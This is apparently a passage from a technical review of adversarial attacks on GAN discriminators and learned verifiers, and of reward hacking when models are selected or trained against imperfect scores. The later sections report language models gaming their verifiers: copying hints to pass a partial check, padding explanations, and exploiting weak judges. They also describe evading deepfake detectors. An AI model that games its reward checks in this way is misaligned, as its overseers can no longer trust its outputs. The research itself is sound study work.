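They do give figures for a direct attack on pixels. With full access to a DCGAN discriminator trained on MNIST digits, they counted how many steps of projected gradient descent it took to change the discriminator's decision.

| Images attacked | Average steps, ordinary training | Average steps, after direct adversarial training |
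|---|---|---|
| Generated | 3.2 | 37.4 |
| Real | 3.9 | 7.4 |

With Li and colleagues' training method, getting a fake accepted took nearly 12 times as many steps, while getting a real digit rejected took only about twice as many. The fakes came from a generator that had not converged, so they were probably easier to reject than a converged generator's output would be. Li and colleagues don't give the step size, so the step counts can't be converted into distances. The training slowed the attacks, but they still eventually succeeded.

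### Direct adversarial training

The method behind these figures is direct adversarial training, or DAT. It attacks real and generated images in every round and trains the discriminator on the results. The attack needs a moving target, because a discriminator's typical scores change during training. Li and colleagues therefore aim each image at the current average for the opposite kind:

1. Draw a batch of real images and generate a batch of fakes. Calculate the discriminator's average output on each batch.
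2. For every fake, take the gradient of the gap between its own output and the average for real images. Move the pixels a step against this gradient, which narrows the gap.
3. Do the same for every real image, with the average for fakes as the target.
4. Update the discriminator on the altered images, with their original labels.
5. After one or more rounds of steps 1 to 4 (five in most of the experiments), update the generator in the usual way, on unaltered images.

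Step 2 changes pixels, although the definition of a fooling input allows only changes to z. Li and colleagues accept the mismatch because searching for a suitable z in every round would take too much computation.

A short derivation connects DAT to the gradient penalty, an older method that adds a cost for a steep discriminator. Take a real image x, and let g(D(x)) be its contribution to the objective that the discriminator maximises. Let c be the average of g(D) over the fakes in the batch, treated as a constant. The perturbation is

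δ(x) = −ε ∇ₓ|g(D(x)) − c|

If ε is small, a first-order approximation gives

g(D(x + δ(x))) ≈ g(D(x)) + ∇ₓg(D(x)) · δ(x)

Suppose that x scores higher than the average fake, as a real image normally should. The expression inside the bars is then positive, so δ(x) is −ε∇ₓg(D(x)). By the chain rule, ∇ₓg(D(x)) equals g′∇ₓD(x), where g′ is the slope of g at the current score. Substituting both gives

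g(D(x + δ(x))) ≈ g(D(x)) − ε g′² ‖∇ₓD(x)‖²

The discriminator is trained to make this large, so it is penalized in proportion to the square of its gradient's length at x. For example, let g(t) = t, as in the Wasserstein GAN, with ε = 0.01 and a score of 2. The attacked image contributes about 1.91 if the gradient has length 3 and about 1.99 if it has length 1, so training favors a flatter score near x.

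If x scores lower than the average fake, the sign changes and the discriminator gains from being steeper. The same holds for a fake that scores higher than the average real image. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a steep score helps the discriminator correct mistakes quickly. DAT therefore flattens the score around images that the discriminator ranks correctly and steepens it around those it ranks wrongly.

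The DAT paper says that its method minimises the discriminator's Lipschitz constant "adaptively", but the derivation supports only a weaker claim. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, while the penalty acts only at the images in each batch. The approximation also requires a small step, but the paper's usual setting is ε = 1, multiplied by a gradient whose length is not fixed. The perturbation shrinks as the discriminator gets flatter, so DAT does not train it to be robust within any fixed distance.

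On CIFAR-10, DAT lowered FID from 19.75 to 17.93 for SNGAN, from 16.75 to 15.34 for SSGAN and from 17.71 to 17.69 for InfoMaxGAN. Li and colleagues also tested which images need to be attacked. With SNGAN, attacking only real images gave an FID of 19.48 and attacking only fakes gave 19.64, so most of the improvement came from attacking both. When they also perturbed the images during the generator's update, training collapsed, with an FID of about 300.

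### Robustness on average

Another way to train a robust discriminator is to penalise the change in score that an attack produces. Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, start with a definition of robustness over the generator's whole output. In their notation D(x) is the raw score before any sigmoid. An attacker u may add to each generated image a perturbation u(z) of length less than δ. The discriminator is robust in expectation if, for every such attacker,

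E_z |D(G(z)) − D(G(z) + u(z))| < ε

Robustness on average is easier to achieve than robustness at every input, but it allows serious failures. Suppose an attacker can raise the scores of 1% of the fakes by 10 but cannot change the others. The average change is only 0.1, but a fake in that 1% can go from a score of −5 to 5, which raises the discriminator's confidence that it is real from 0.7% to 99.3%. An attacker who wants to get one fake past a verifier can pick it from that 1%.

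To train for this property, Zhou and Krähenbühl subtract λρ from the discriminator's objective, where λ is a weight and

ρ(D, G) = E_z max over ‖v‖ < δ of (D(G(z)) − D(G(z) + v))²

The maximum stands for the strongest attack v on each fake. In practice they approximate it with a single step along the gradient. Their theorem limits how far an attack can move the best discriminator under the new objective. The proof compares it with a discriminator that outputs 0 for every input:

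1. Let f be the function that the GAN loss applies to a score, with f never positive. In the original GAN, f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t)).
2. The constant discriminator has ρ = 0, because no attack changes its output. Its value under the new objective is 2f(0), one f(0) for real images and one for fakes.
3. The best discriminator D∗ does at least as well, so L(D∗) − λρ(D∗) ≥ 2f(0), where L is the unpenalised GAN objective.
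4. L(D∗) is at most 0, since f is never positive. Hence ρ(D∗) ≤ −2f(0)/λ.
5. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The expected change in score under any allowed attack is therefore at most √(−2f(0)/λ).

For the original GAN, f(0) is −log 2, so the bound is about 1.18/√λ. Raising λ from 1 to 100 lowers the bound from 1.18 to 0.118. The theorem does not cover the Wasserstein loss, which can be positive. It also assumes that each round of training finds the best discriminator and the strongest attack, and real training does neither.

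The bound also implies nothing about accuracy. The constant discriminator used in the proof is perfectly robust but cannot tell a real image from a fake one. As λ grows, the bound forces the discriminator's scores near the fakes to become flat, whether or not they are correct.

Zhou and Krähenbühl found that this penalty often regularised too weakly. They proposed a stronger version, robust feature matching, which compares the outputs of the discriminator's second-to-last layer before and after the attack. The final score is a weighted sum of these outputs, so the network could reduce the penalty simply by shrinking the outputs and enlarging the weights. A second term that penalises large weights prevents this.

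### A smaller gain on repetition

On CIFAR-10 with the original GAN loss, Zhou and Krähenbühl's penalty lowered the FID from 34.25 to 24.06. They also trained GANs in 55 randomly chosen configurations, and robust feature matching produced the best images in 37 of them. The gradient penalty was best in 11, added noise in 6, and no regularisation in 1. They report no attack success rates, so it is unknown how much harder their discriminators were to fool.

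Li and colleagues later ran the same methods on CIFAR-10, starting from Zhou and Krähenbühl's public code. The FID scores of the two studies differ considerably:

| Study and loss | None | Gradient penalty | Penalty ρ | Robust feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Krähenbühl, original | 34.25 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| Li and colleagues, original | 30.20 | 27.80 | 29.37 | 27.89 |
| Zhou and Krähenbühl, least squares | 32.03 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
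| Li and colleagues, least squares | 25.20 | 24.40 | 26.49 | 26.05 |
| Zhou and Krähenbühl, Wasserstein | 41.58 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |
| Li and colleagues, Wasserstein | 29.43 | 26.03 | 27.26 | 26.83 |

In the repetition, ρ improved the original GAN by less than 1 point instead of 10, and it made the least-squares GAN worse. The gradient penalty beat both robust methods with all three losses, whereas in the first study robust feature matching beat it every time. Zhou and Krähenbühl tuned the settings separately for every combination of loss and method. Li and colleagues used a different learning rate and were testing a rival method, which scored 26.98, 24.38 and 25.67 in the same comparison. Either fact might explain some of the difference. The gain from 34.25 to 24.06 is not a reliable estimate of what discriminator robustness does for image quality, let alone for verification.

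### Robustness of the class labels

Some GANs use a discriminator with two outputs, one that classifies an image as real or fake and one that names the object in it. Accuracy under attack has been measured for one such discriminator, which Liu and Hsieh trained in *Rob-GAN* by attacking the real images with projected gradient descent before each update. They then fine-tuned the object-naming output on attacked real and generated images.

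Liu and Hsieh added a generator to address a weakness of adversarial training, the practice of training a classifier on attacked images. Such a classifier resists attacks near its training images much better than attacks near new ones. They measured the slope of its loss and found that it settled at a low level on the training images but kept growing on test images. A generator can supply new images between the training examples, so the classifier can learn to keep its loss flat there too.

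They compared the result with ordinary adversarial training of the same network. The attacker had full access and could change each pixel value by the amount shown, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Dataset | Largest change per value | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 81.45% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 69.15% | 70.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 53.74% | 57.43% |
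| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 23.58% | 30.25% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0 | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.01 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.02 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.03 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

The generator helped most against the stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, but the network was still wrong on about 70% of images after a change of 0.08, or about 10 brightness levels out of 255. On ImageNet, much of the advantage existed before any attack.

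These accuracies are for naming the object in an image, not for telling real images from fakes. The two outputs share most of their layers, so robustness in one might carry over to the other, but fine-tuning trained the network only to name objects. Using the network as a verifier would require testing its real-or-fake output separately.

Liu and Hsieh also give an inequality for the real/fake score. Suppose the discriminator scores all of a generator's images near 0, then scores them near 1 after one update of the generator's weights. If L_D is the discriminator's Lipschitz constant and L_G limits how fast the images change with the weights, the weights must have moved by at least about 1/(L_D L_G). With L_D L_G = 1,000, the minimum is 0.001. They use this to explain slow GAN training, since a generator can fool a steep discriminator without improving its images much. The inequality gives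 only a minimum, so a steep discriminator makes this possible but not certain. In their experiments, attacking the real images made training converge three to seven times faster.

### Discriminators as guards for other networks

A discriminator can also screen the inputs to a different network. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, took images that attacks had altered to fool a classifier and scored them with the discriminator of a GAN trained on the same dataset. Across several attacks and datasets, the discriminator gave the altered images lower scores than real ones. But on CIFAR-10 it gave some real images low scores too, so a threshold strict enough to catch the altered images would also reject real ones.

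How much protection this offers depends on whether the attacker knew about the discriminator. A perturbation computed only from the classifier's gradient is not chosen to keep the discriminator's score high, so a low score is unsurprising. An attacker who knows about the discriminator can search for a change that fools the classifier and also keeps the score above the threshold. This search is harder, but Liu and colleagues' attack on real photographs suggests that an ordinary discriminator's score is easy to change. A good detection rate against attackers who ignore the discriminator is therefore weak evidence about attackers who account for it.

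### Detectors of generated images

Like a GAN discriminator, a forensic detector of generated images is a classifier that separates real images from generated ones. Its developers train it on images they have collected, without a generator that adapts to it during training. Attacks on forensic detectors are therefore evidence about a related kind of learned verifier, whose weights are fixed before the attack.

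Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, tested attacks on a detector that was among the best of its time. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score for being fake than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detector scored 0.95 before the attacks.

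An AUC also limits what any threshold can achieve. Suppose a threshold rejects a share r of the fakes and accepts a share q of the real images. Whenever one draws a rejected fake and an accepted real image, the detector has ranked the pair correctly, so r × q cannot exceed the AUC. With q set to 95%, this gives a minimum for the share of fakes that get through:

| Attacker's access | What the attacker changed | AUC | Fakes accepted if 95% of the real images in the test are |
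|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The lowest bit of the pixels | 0.0005 | at least 99.9% |
| Full | 1% of the image area | 0.08 | at least 91% |
| Full | One noise pattern in the generator's latent space | 0.17 | at least 82% |
| None | The image, without access to the detector | 0.22 | at least 76% |

The last row is the most troubling for anyone hoping to protect a verifier by keeping its weights secret. However, the figures are for one detector from 2020 and don't show how well later detectors resist attack. The latent-space attack is the closest to Li and colleagues' definition because its output still comes from the generator.

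### Lipschitz limits

Adversarial training makes a discriminator harder to fool with the attacks used in testing, but a stronger attack may still succeed. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee against every attack within a certain distance.

GAN researchers adopted such limits to make training more stable, and Zhou and Krähenbühl use a one-dimensional example to show why. All the real data are at 0, all the generated data are at θ, and the discriminator is D(x) = ψx. If ψ is unbounded, the discriminator can separate the two points as strongly at θ = 0.001 as at θ = 2, so its objective doesn't reflect the generator's progress toward the data. If |ψ| is at most K, the scores differ by at most K|θ|, which shrinks steadily as the generator approaches the data.

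Three methods of bounding the Lipschitz constant are common. *Weight clipping* forces every weight back into a fixed range after each update. The bound is loose, because the same range allows both very steep and very flat networks. For example, if weights are clipped to between −0.01 and 0.01, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs can stretch a difference between two inputs by a factor of 10 when every weight is 0.01, and four such layers in a row can stretch it by 10,000. If the weights have the same size but random signs, each layer stretches differences by a factor of about 0.6 at most, and four layers together by less than 0.2.

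The *gradient penalty* penalises the discriminator when the length of its gradient differs from 1. Training applies it at random points on the lines between real and generated images. Some variants penalise only lengths above 1, and others push the length towards 0, as DAT mostly does. All of them act only on a sample of points, so the discriminator can still be steep elsewhere, including at inputs that no generator has produced. Too strong a penalty can also worsen the generated images. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a penalty that drove all gradient lengths towards 0 raised the Wasserstein GAN's FID from 29.43 to 43.06.

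*Spectral normalisation* works on the weights and so applies to all inputs. During training, it estimates the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs and divides the layer's weights by that factor. If the estimates are accurate, each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network, because ReLUs never stretch a difference.

The bound can be far above the true value. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 1 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. The bound for the pair is 1, but together they shrink both coordinates to a tenth. Such a network is flatter than the limit requires, so it is somewhat less able to separate valid inputs from nearby invalid ones. Liu and Hsieh therefore prefer to encourage a small slope only near real images, which gives the network more freedom but loses the guarantee.

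The guarantee itself takes one line to prove. Suppose a verifier accepts when D(x) ≥ τ, and it rejects an input x with a margin m, so D(x) = τ − m. If the Lipschitz constant is at most K, any other input x′ satisfies

D(x′) ≤ τ − m + K‖x′ − x‖

The right-hand side is below τ whenever the distance between x and x′ is less than m/K. No attack within that distance can get the input accepted, regardless of the attacker's computing power or knowledge of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image with m = 3 and K = 1, the safe distance is 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, shifts each value by about 7 brightness levels.

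The safe distance depends only on the ratio of the margin m to the constant K. Multiplying every score and the threshold by 10 multiplies both m and K by 10, so the safe distance stays the same. Lowering K therefore doesn't help if the margins shrink in proportion.

The earlier result on latent space also limits the margins. If a discriminator accepts 1% of a generator's images, at least half of the fakes lie within 2.33L of an accepted image, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. Those fakes score at most 2.33KL below the threshold, so their safe distance cannot exceed 2.33L, however the discriminator is trained. A larger safe distance for most fakes requires a lower false-acceptance rate or a generator with a larger L.

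Finally, the guarantee protects incorrect decisions as well as correct ones. Suppose the valid inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, the generator produces numbers near −1, and training yields D(x) = x with a threshold of −0.5. The Lipschitz constant is 1, and the verifier classifies all its training data correctly. It rejects −1 with a margin of 0.5, so no change smaller than 0.5 gets that input accepted. But it also accepts 1,000, which is invalid, with a margin of 1,000.5. Here the guarantee helps the attacker, because every input within 1,000.5 of 1,000 is accepted too. An attacker who doesn't need to stay near a particular rejected input can keep raising the score.

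## Selecting and training outputs against a discriminator's score

Selecting outputs by a verifier's score, or training a generator on that score, is also a search for high-scoring inputs, even if nobody means to fool the verifier. A filter searches the least, because it accepts or rejects each output as it comes. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Training goes further by changing the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more common.

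Most recent measurements of this pressure come from language models. Their verifiers include small regression models, other language models and hand-written programs, so the results apply to GAN discriminators only by analogy. Imitation-learning discriminators are much more similar to GAN discriminators. Experimenters need both a proxy score from the verifier under test and a reference score for the same output from a more trusted check, such as running a program instead of judging its text.

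### Filtering when valid outputs are rare

Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is valid, and a verifier accepts 95% of valid candidates and 1% of invalid ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are valid and 99,900 are not. The verifier accepts 95 of the valid ones and 999 of the invalid ones, so only 95 of the 1,094 accepted candidates, or 8.7%, are valid. This happens without an adversary and with the verifier's error rates exactly as specified.

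In general, let π be the share of candidates that are valid, t the share of valid ones that the verifier accepts, and f its false-acceptance rate. The share of accepted candidates that are valid is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With t at 95%, this gives:

| Valid candidates | Valid share of accepted ones, f = 1% | Valid share of accepted ones, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
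| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 8.7% |

On a test set with equal numbers of valid and invalid examples, 99% of the examples the verifier accepts would be valid. But it would be nearly useless for finding a rare valid output, such as a correct proof among thousands of failed attempts.

A second verifier can help if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Passing one filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is valid by t/f, which is 95 here. If the second verifier has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, passing both raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 9 to 1, so 90% of the candidates that pass both are valid. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 8.7%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites one in which nine leading language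 models, acting as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Raising the threshold is another option, but it improves the valid share only if it removes invalid candidates proportionally faster than valid ones.

### Picking the highest score

Best-of-n selection favours candidates that are good and also candidates that the verifier overrates. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) is an early example with language models, in which a learned verifier ranks candidate solutions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of increasing optimisation against a fixed learned reward model, using another learned model as the reference. The reward model's score kept rising, while the reference model's score peaked and then fell.

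Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out a simple model of selection. Each candidate has a quality G and a proxy score P. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. It is then possible to write

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is a standard normal number independent of P. Selection looks only at P, so the winner's Z still averages 0, and the winner's average quality is ρ times its average score. With ρ = 0.5, the best of 100 candidates has an average score of 2.51 and an average quality of 1.25. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 3.85 and 1.93. The winner gets better, but the amount by which the verifier overrates it grows too.

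A verifier with a lower correlation ρ therefore needs more candidates. For large n, it needs about n^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect verifier with n. With ρ = 0.5 and n = 10, this formula gives 10,000, but solving for the exact averages gives fewer than 600. In Reddy and Karmakar's tests, the formula also overstated the number of candidates needed, by up to 24 times at small n.

In this model, quality never falls as n increases, but it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Quality can fall only if the verifier's errors are worst among the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose again that 1 candidate in 1,000 is valid, and the verifier scores every valid one at 0.9. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 is invalid but scores 0.99, and all other candidates score below 0.9.

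| Candidates drawn | Chance that the winner is valid | Chance that the winner is the overrated kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 9.5% |
| 2,400 | 72% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | more than 99.99% |

Increasing n mostly raises the chance of finding a valid candidate until n reaches about 2,400, after which it mostly raises the chance of finding one that the discriminator overrates. Overrated candidates are so rare that a test on 1,000 random candidates misses them about nine times in ten, but they determine which candidate is selected when n is large.

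Reddy and Karmakar observed such a rise and fall in a small programming task, which was to recover a hidden program of four steps, each chosen from six operations on whole numbers. The reference score was the share of eight inputs for which a candidate program gave the right output. The learned verifier was a linear regression on how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations appeared. When selection used the reference score itself, the average result rose from 0.079 with one candidate to 0.831 with 2,048. When it used the regression's score, the reference score peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.104 at 2,048.

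The decline did not appear in a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs, where the regression's picks levelled off at about 0.19. The picks of a stronger learned verifier, made of decision trees with 359 input features, kept improving up to 4,096 candidates and reached 0.357. That was only 59% of the result from selecting by running the programs, down from 94% with few candidates. Selecting from more candidates wasted effort in both cases, but whether it made the results worse depended on the task and the verifier.

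They also tested language models as judges of Python code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to problems from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and judged them without running the code. Its picks reached 83.5% of the best available picks' reference score with two candidates per problem, and 72.9% with 32. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, the percentage fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

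The weaker judge made large errors even on solutions that were not written to deceive it. Reddy and Karmakar picked the solution it overrated most from 32 ordinary ones, and the average overrating was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, because they needed the reference scores to find these solutions, and the judge might have scored another candidate higher. They had also asked a language model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, but most of that code was correct, so the comparison provides little evidence about deliberate attacks.

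### Training and the growth of accepted errors

Selecting outputs by their score doesn't change the generator, but training on the score does, so an error that earns a reward becomes more common in the next round. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines the reward for a language model's answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this process for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

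Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). Writing p′ and q′ for the rates of change during training, it changes at the rate

(1 − q)p′ − pq′

The probability of a correct answer therefore falls whenever pq′ exceeds (1 − q)p′. For example, if p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward increases but the probability of a correct answer drops from 0.42 to 0.35.

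Moya and colleagues then derive when q grows. They treat training as a smooth climb along the exact gradient of p, and call an accepted error a hack. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients, with respect to the generator's weights, of the log-probability of a correct answer, a hack and a rejected answer. The share of hacks grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The product on the left is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The part with q is never negative, and it makes common hacks reinforce themselves.

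Whether rare hacks spread depends on how the generator represents its answers. Suppose there are three answers, one of each kind, and each has its own adjustable weight in a softmax, which turns the weights into probabilities. The product is then −1 and the squared length is 2, so hacks spread only if q is already above 1/2, and rare hacks fade.

Now let all three answers depend on a single weight that controls, say, how confident an answer sounds. The rejected answer has none of this quality, the correct answer has one unit and the hack has two. The product is now 1, so the share of hacks grows from any starting point. Every increase in the weight multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the rejected one by some factor k, and the odds of the hack against the correct answer by the same k. Starting from 10% correct answers and 0.1% hacks, training goes as follows:

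| k | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 55% | 50% | 5% |
| 30 | 81% | 63% | 19% |
| 100 | 96% | 48% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 9% | 91% |

The reward rises throughout, but correctness rises with it only for a while, so good early results would not have revealed the problem. The second case is possible because a neural network shares its weights among many kinds of answers, but a particular network is not guaranteed to behave this way.

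In their language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier was a program that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it was a hack that passed the check without solving the task. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The set-up made hacking easy because the model had already been trained on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. The experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

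No analysis of the training record alone could have revealed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, answers and rewards have the same distribution whether all accepted answers are correct or some are hacks, because the verifier gives correct answers and hacks the same reward. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers against the truth and used the results to steer training away from hacks, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

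### Rewards for padding and for partial answers

A coded check can also measure the wrong property. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the correct score for every answer can be computed. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool the agent requests. A language model must explain the decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features matter and score the explanation.

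One of their proxies checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to determine the decision, so citing extra features never lowers its score. If three features determine a decision and the model cites those three and five others, it still gets the maximum proxy score. The reference score, which combines recall (1) and precision (3/8), is only 0.55.

After 150 training steps against this proxy, the model scored 0.940 on the proxy for rule sets it had not seen in training, but its reference score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. It had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The same model trained on the exact score reached 0.871 on average. A proxy that rewarded only recall led to the same behaviour, with a final proxy score of 0.974 and a reference score of 0.692.

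Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each proxy scored the worse of two explanations higher. The sufficiency check did so 20.8% of the time, and a version of the exact check that misread 30% of the features at random did so 30.8% of the time. The random errors diluted the reward but didn't teach the model to pad. The sufficiency check's systematic errors were more dangerous because the model could learn to trigger them. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a proxy is to train against.

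The damage from the sufficiency check was positive in all ten replication runs and more than two standard errors above zero in seven. Its size varied too much for a general estimate.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studies language models as verifiers. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a medical or scientific question. The verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini was the weak verifier, GPT-OSS-120B was the strong one, and a panel of three leading models was the reference.

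Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit since the last check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Verifier | Field | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
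| Strong | Science | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only 10.3% of the weak verifier's judgments in medicine and 19.8% in science were wrong credits. These percentages are of all judgments and count a credit as wrong if a majority of the panel judged it wrong, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of new credits.

Part of the rise could have occurred even if the model had learned nothing about the verifier's weaknesses. Once an answer earns credit for the easy criteria, new credits have to come from the hard ones, and the verifier's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits even if it makes them at a constant rate. But training against the weak verifier did harm the model after a certain point. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200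 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

The wrong credits were mostly ordinary misjudgments. In 36% of cases, the verifier credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, it treated unstated content as if it were in the answer. The rest were vague matches, such as an answer on the right topic that lacked the required claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

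A better verifier also can't fix a rubric that omits something important. Even when the strong verifier was used in training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### Discriminators as rewards in imitation learning

In generative adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator rewards an agent for behaving like an expert. The discriminator keeps learning as the agent changes, so it might be able to detect when the agent exploits it.

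*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes a different failure. Early in training, the discriminator can identify the agent by its poor performance. Later the agent often succeeds, but the training labels still count all of its behaviour as negative, so the discriminator has to find some other difference. In camera images, a difference in lighting may be enough. Xu and Denil cite work by Żołna and colleagues on discriminators that rely on such irrelevant features. The agent then receives a low reward however well it does the task, which in a verifier would mean rejecting correct outputs.

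Other researchers had tried to stop this by limiting the discriminator's capacity, hiding some information from it or altering its training images. Xu and Denil change the labels instead. The expert's episodes are examples of success, but the agent's are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of the agent's episodes that succeed. If its successes look like the expert's, then

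share of agent's episodes accepted = η × (share of expert's accepted) + (1 − η) × (false-acceptance rate)

For example, suppose the discriminator accepts 90% of the expert's episodes and 60% of the agent's, and η is 0.5. Then 0.6 = 0.45 + 0.5f, so the false-acceptance rate f is 30%. Training can reduce this estimate without any labelled failures. It uses a smooth loss instead of these counts, but the reasoning is the same.

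The estimate depends heavily on η. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the same counts give a false-acceptance rate of 15%. The estimate also assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's, which fails if the lighting differs between them. A discriminator that classifies episodes by lighting accepts all of the expert's episodes and none of the agent's. With η at 0.5, the formula then gives an impossible false-acceptance rate of −100%.

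Xu and Denil therefore use a version of the method that stops rewarding the discriminator once the estimated loss on failures drops to about zero. A discriminator that judges by lighting then scores as well as one that recognises success, so the correction removes the incentive to use the lighting but does not rule it out. They report that the method nevertheless largely eliminated the problem and clearly outperformed a strengthened form of adversarial imitation in tests that included two robot tasks with camera images.

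Xu and Denil apply the same idea to the opposite failure. A reward model trained on human ratings may greatly overrate situations that nobody rated, and an agent can learn to seek them out. These situations are like the invalid input C in the earlier table, for which the training objective left the discriminator's score undetermined. Xu and Denil train a second network to recognise situations that resemble the rated ones, and set the reward to zero for all others. The unlabelled examples come from the agent's own experience, so this network learns about situations the agent actually encounters.

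### Frozen and updated verifiers

Imitation learning shows that updating a verifier can make it worse if the labels record where an output came from instead of whether it is valid. Reddy and Karmakar returned to the small programming task to test updates with better labels. They replaced best-of-n selection with a search that proposed 16 altered programs at each step and moved to the one with the highest score.

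Against the frozen regression, the search got stuck within about 15 steps, and the reference score stayed at 0.178. Every 25 steps, another version ran 25 of the programs the search had visited and retrained the regression on the results. The reference score reached 0.297 after 250 steps. When the search used the result of running each program as its score, the reference score reached 0.869. Retraining recovered only a small part of the difference, perhaps because a regression on counts of operations can't represent what a program does.

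When Reddy and Karmakar repeated this comparison on a larger scale with criteria fixed in advance, it failed. The search ended at 0.207 with updating and 0.211 without. They traced the failure to an error in the search. After the regression changed, the search still compared new programs with the old score of its current program. Updating gave 0.282 once they corrected this, but they made the correction after seeing the result. A different search, designed to move to parts of the program space that the update had not covered, also did better with updating, at 0.279 against 0.206.

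They then trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for 400 steps to write Python code. The verifier was a regression on visible features of the code, which they had fitted beforehand to 1,600 programs they had run. In two of the four versions, they updated the verifier every 25 steps with labels for 10% of the recent outputs.

| Reward | Final proxy score | Final reference score | Highest reference score during training |
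|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen regression | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Regression updated with a language model's judgments | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Regression updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results alone | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The model trained against the frozen regression ended with the highest proxy score and the lowest reference score, and its outputs shrank to about 17 tokens (words or parts of words). Updating the regression helped even when the labels came from a fallible judge, but updating it with test results helped more. The judge's labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average, so the version updated with them was partly learning a different target.

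Each row describes a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The control run, which was rewarded by test results, also ended well below its peak, so verifier error cannot explain all of the decline in the other rows. But the gap between the control's final score of 0.460 and the 0.063 reached with the frozen regression is probably too large to be due to chance.
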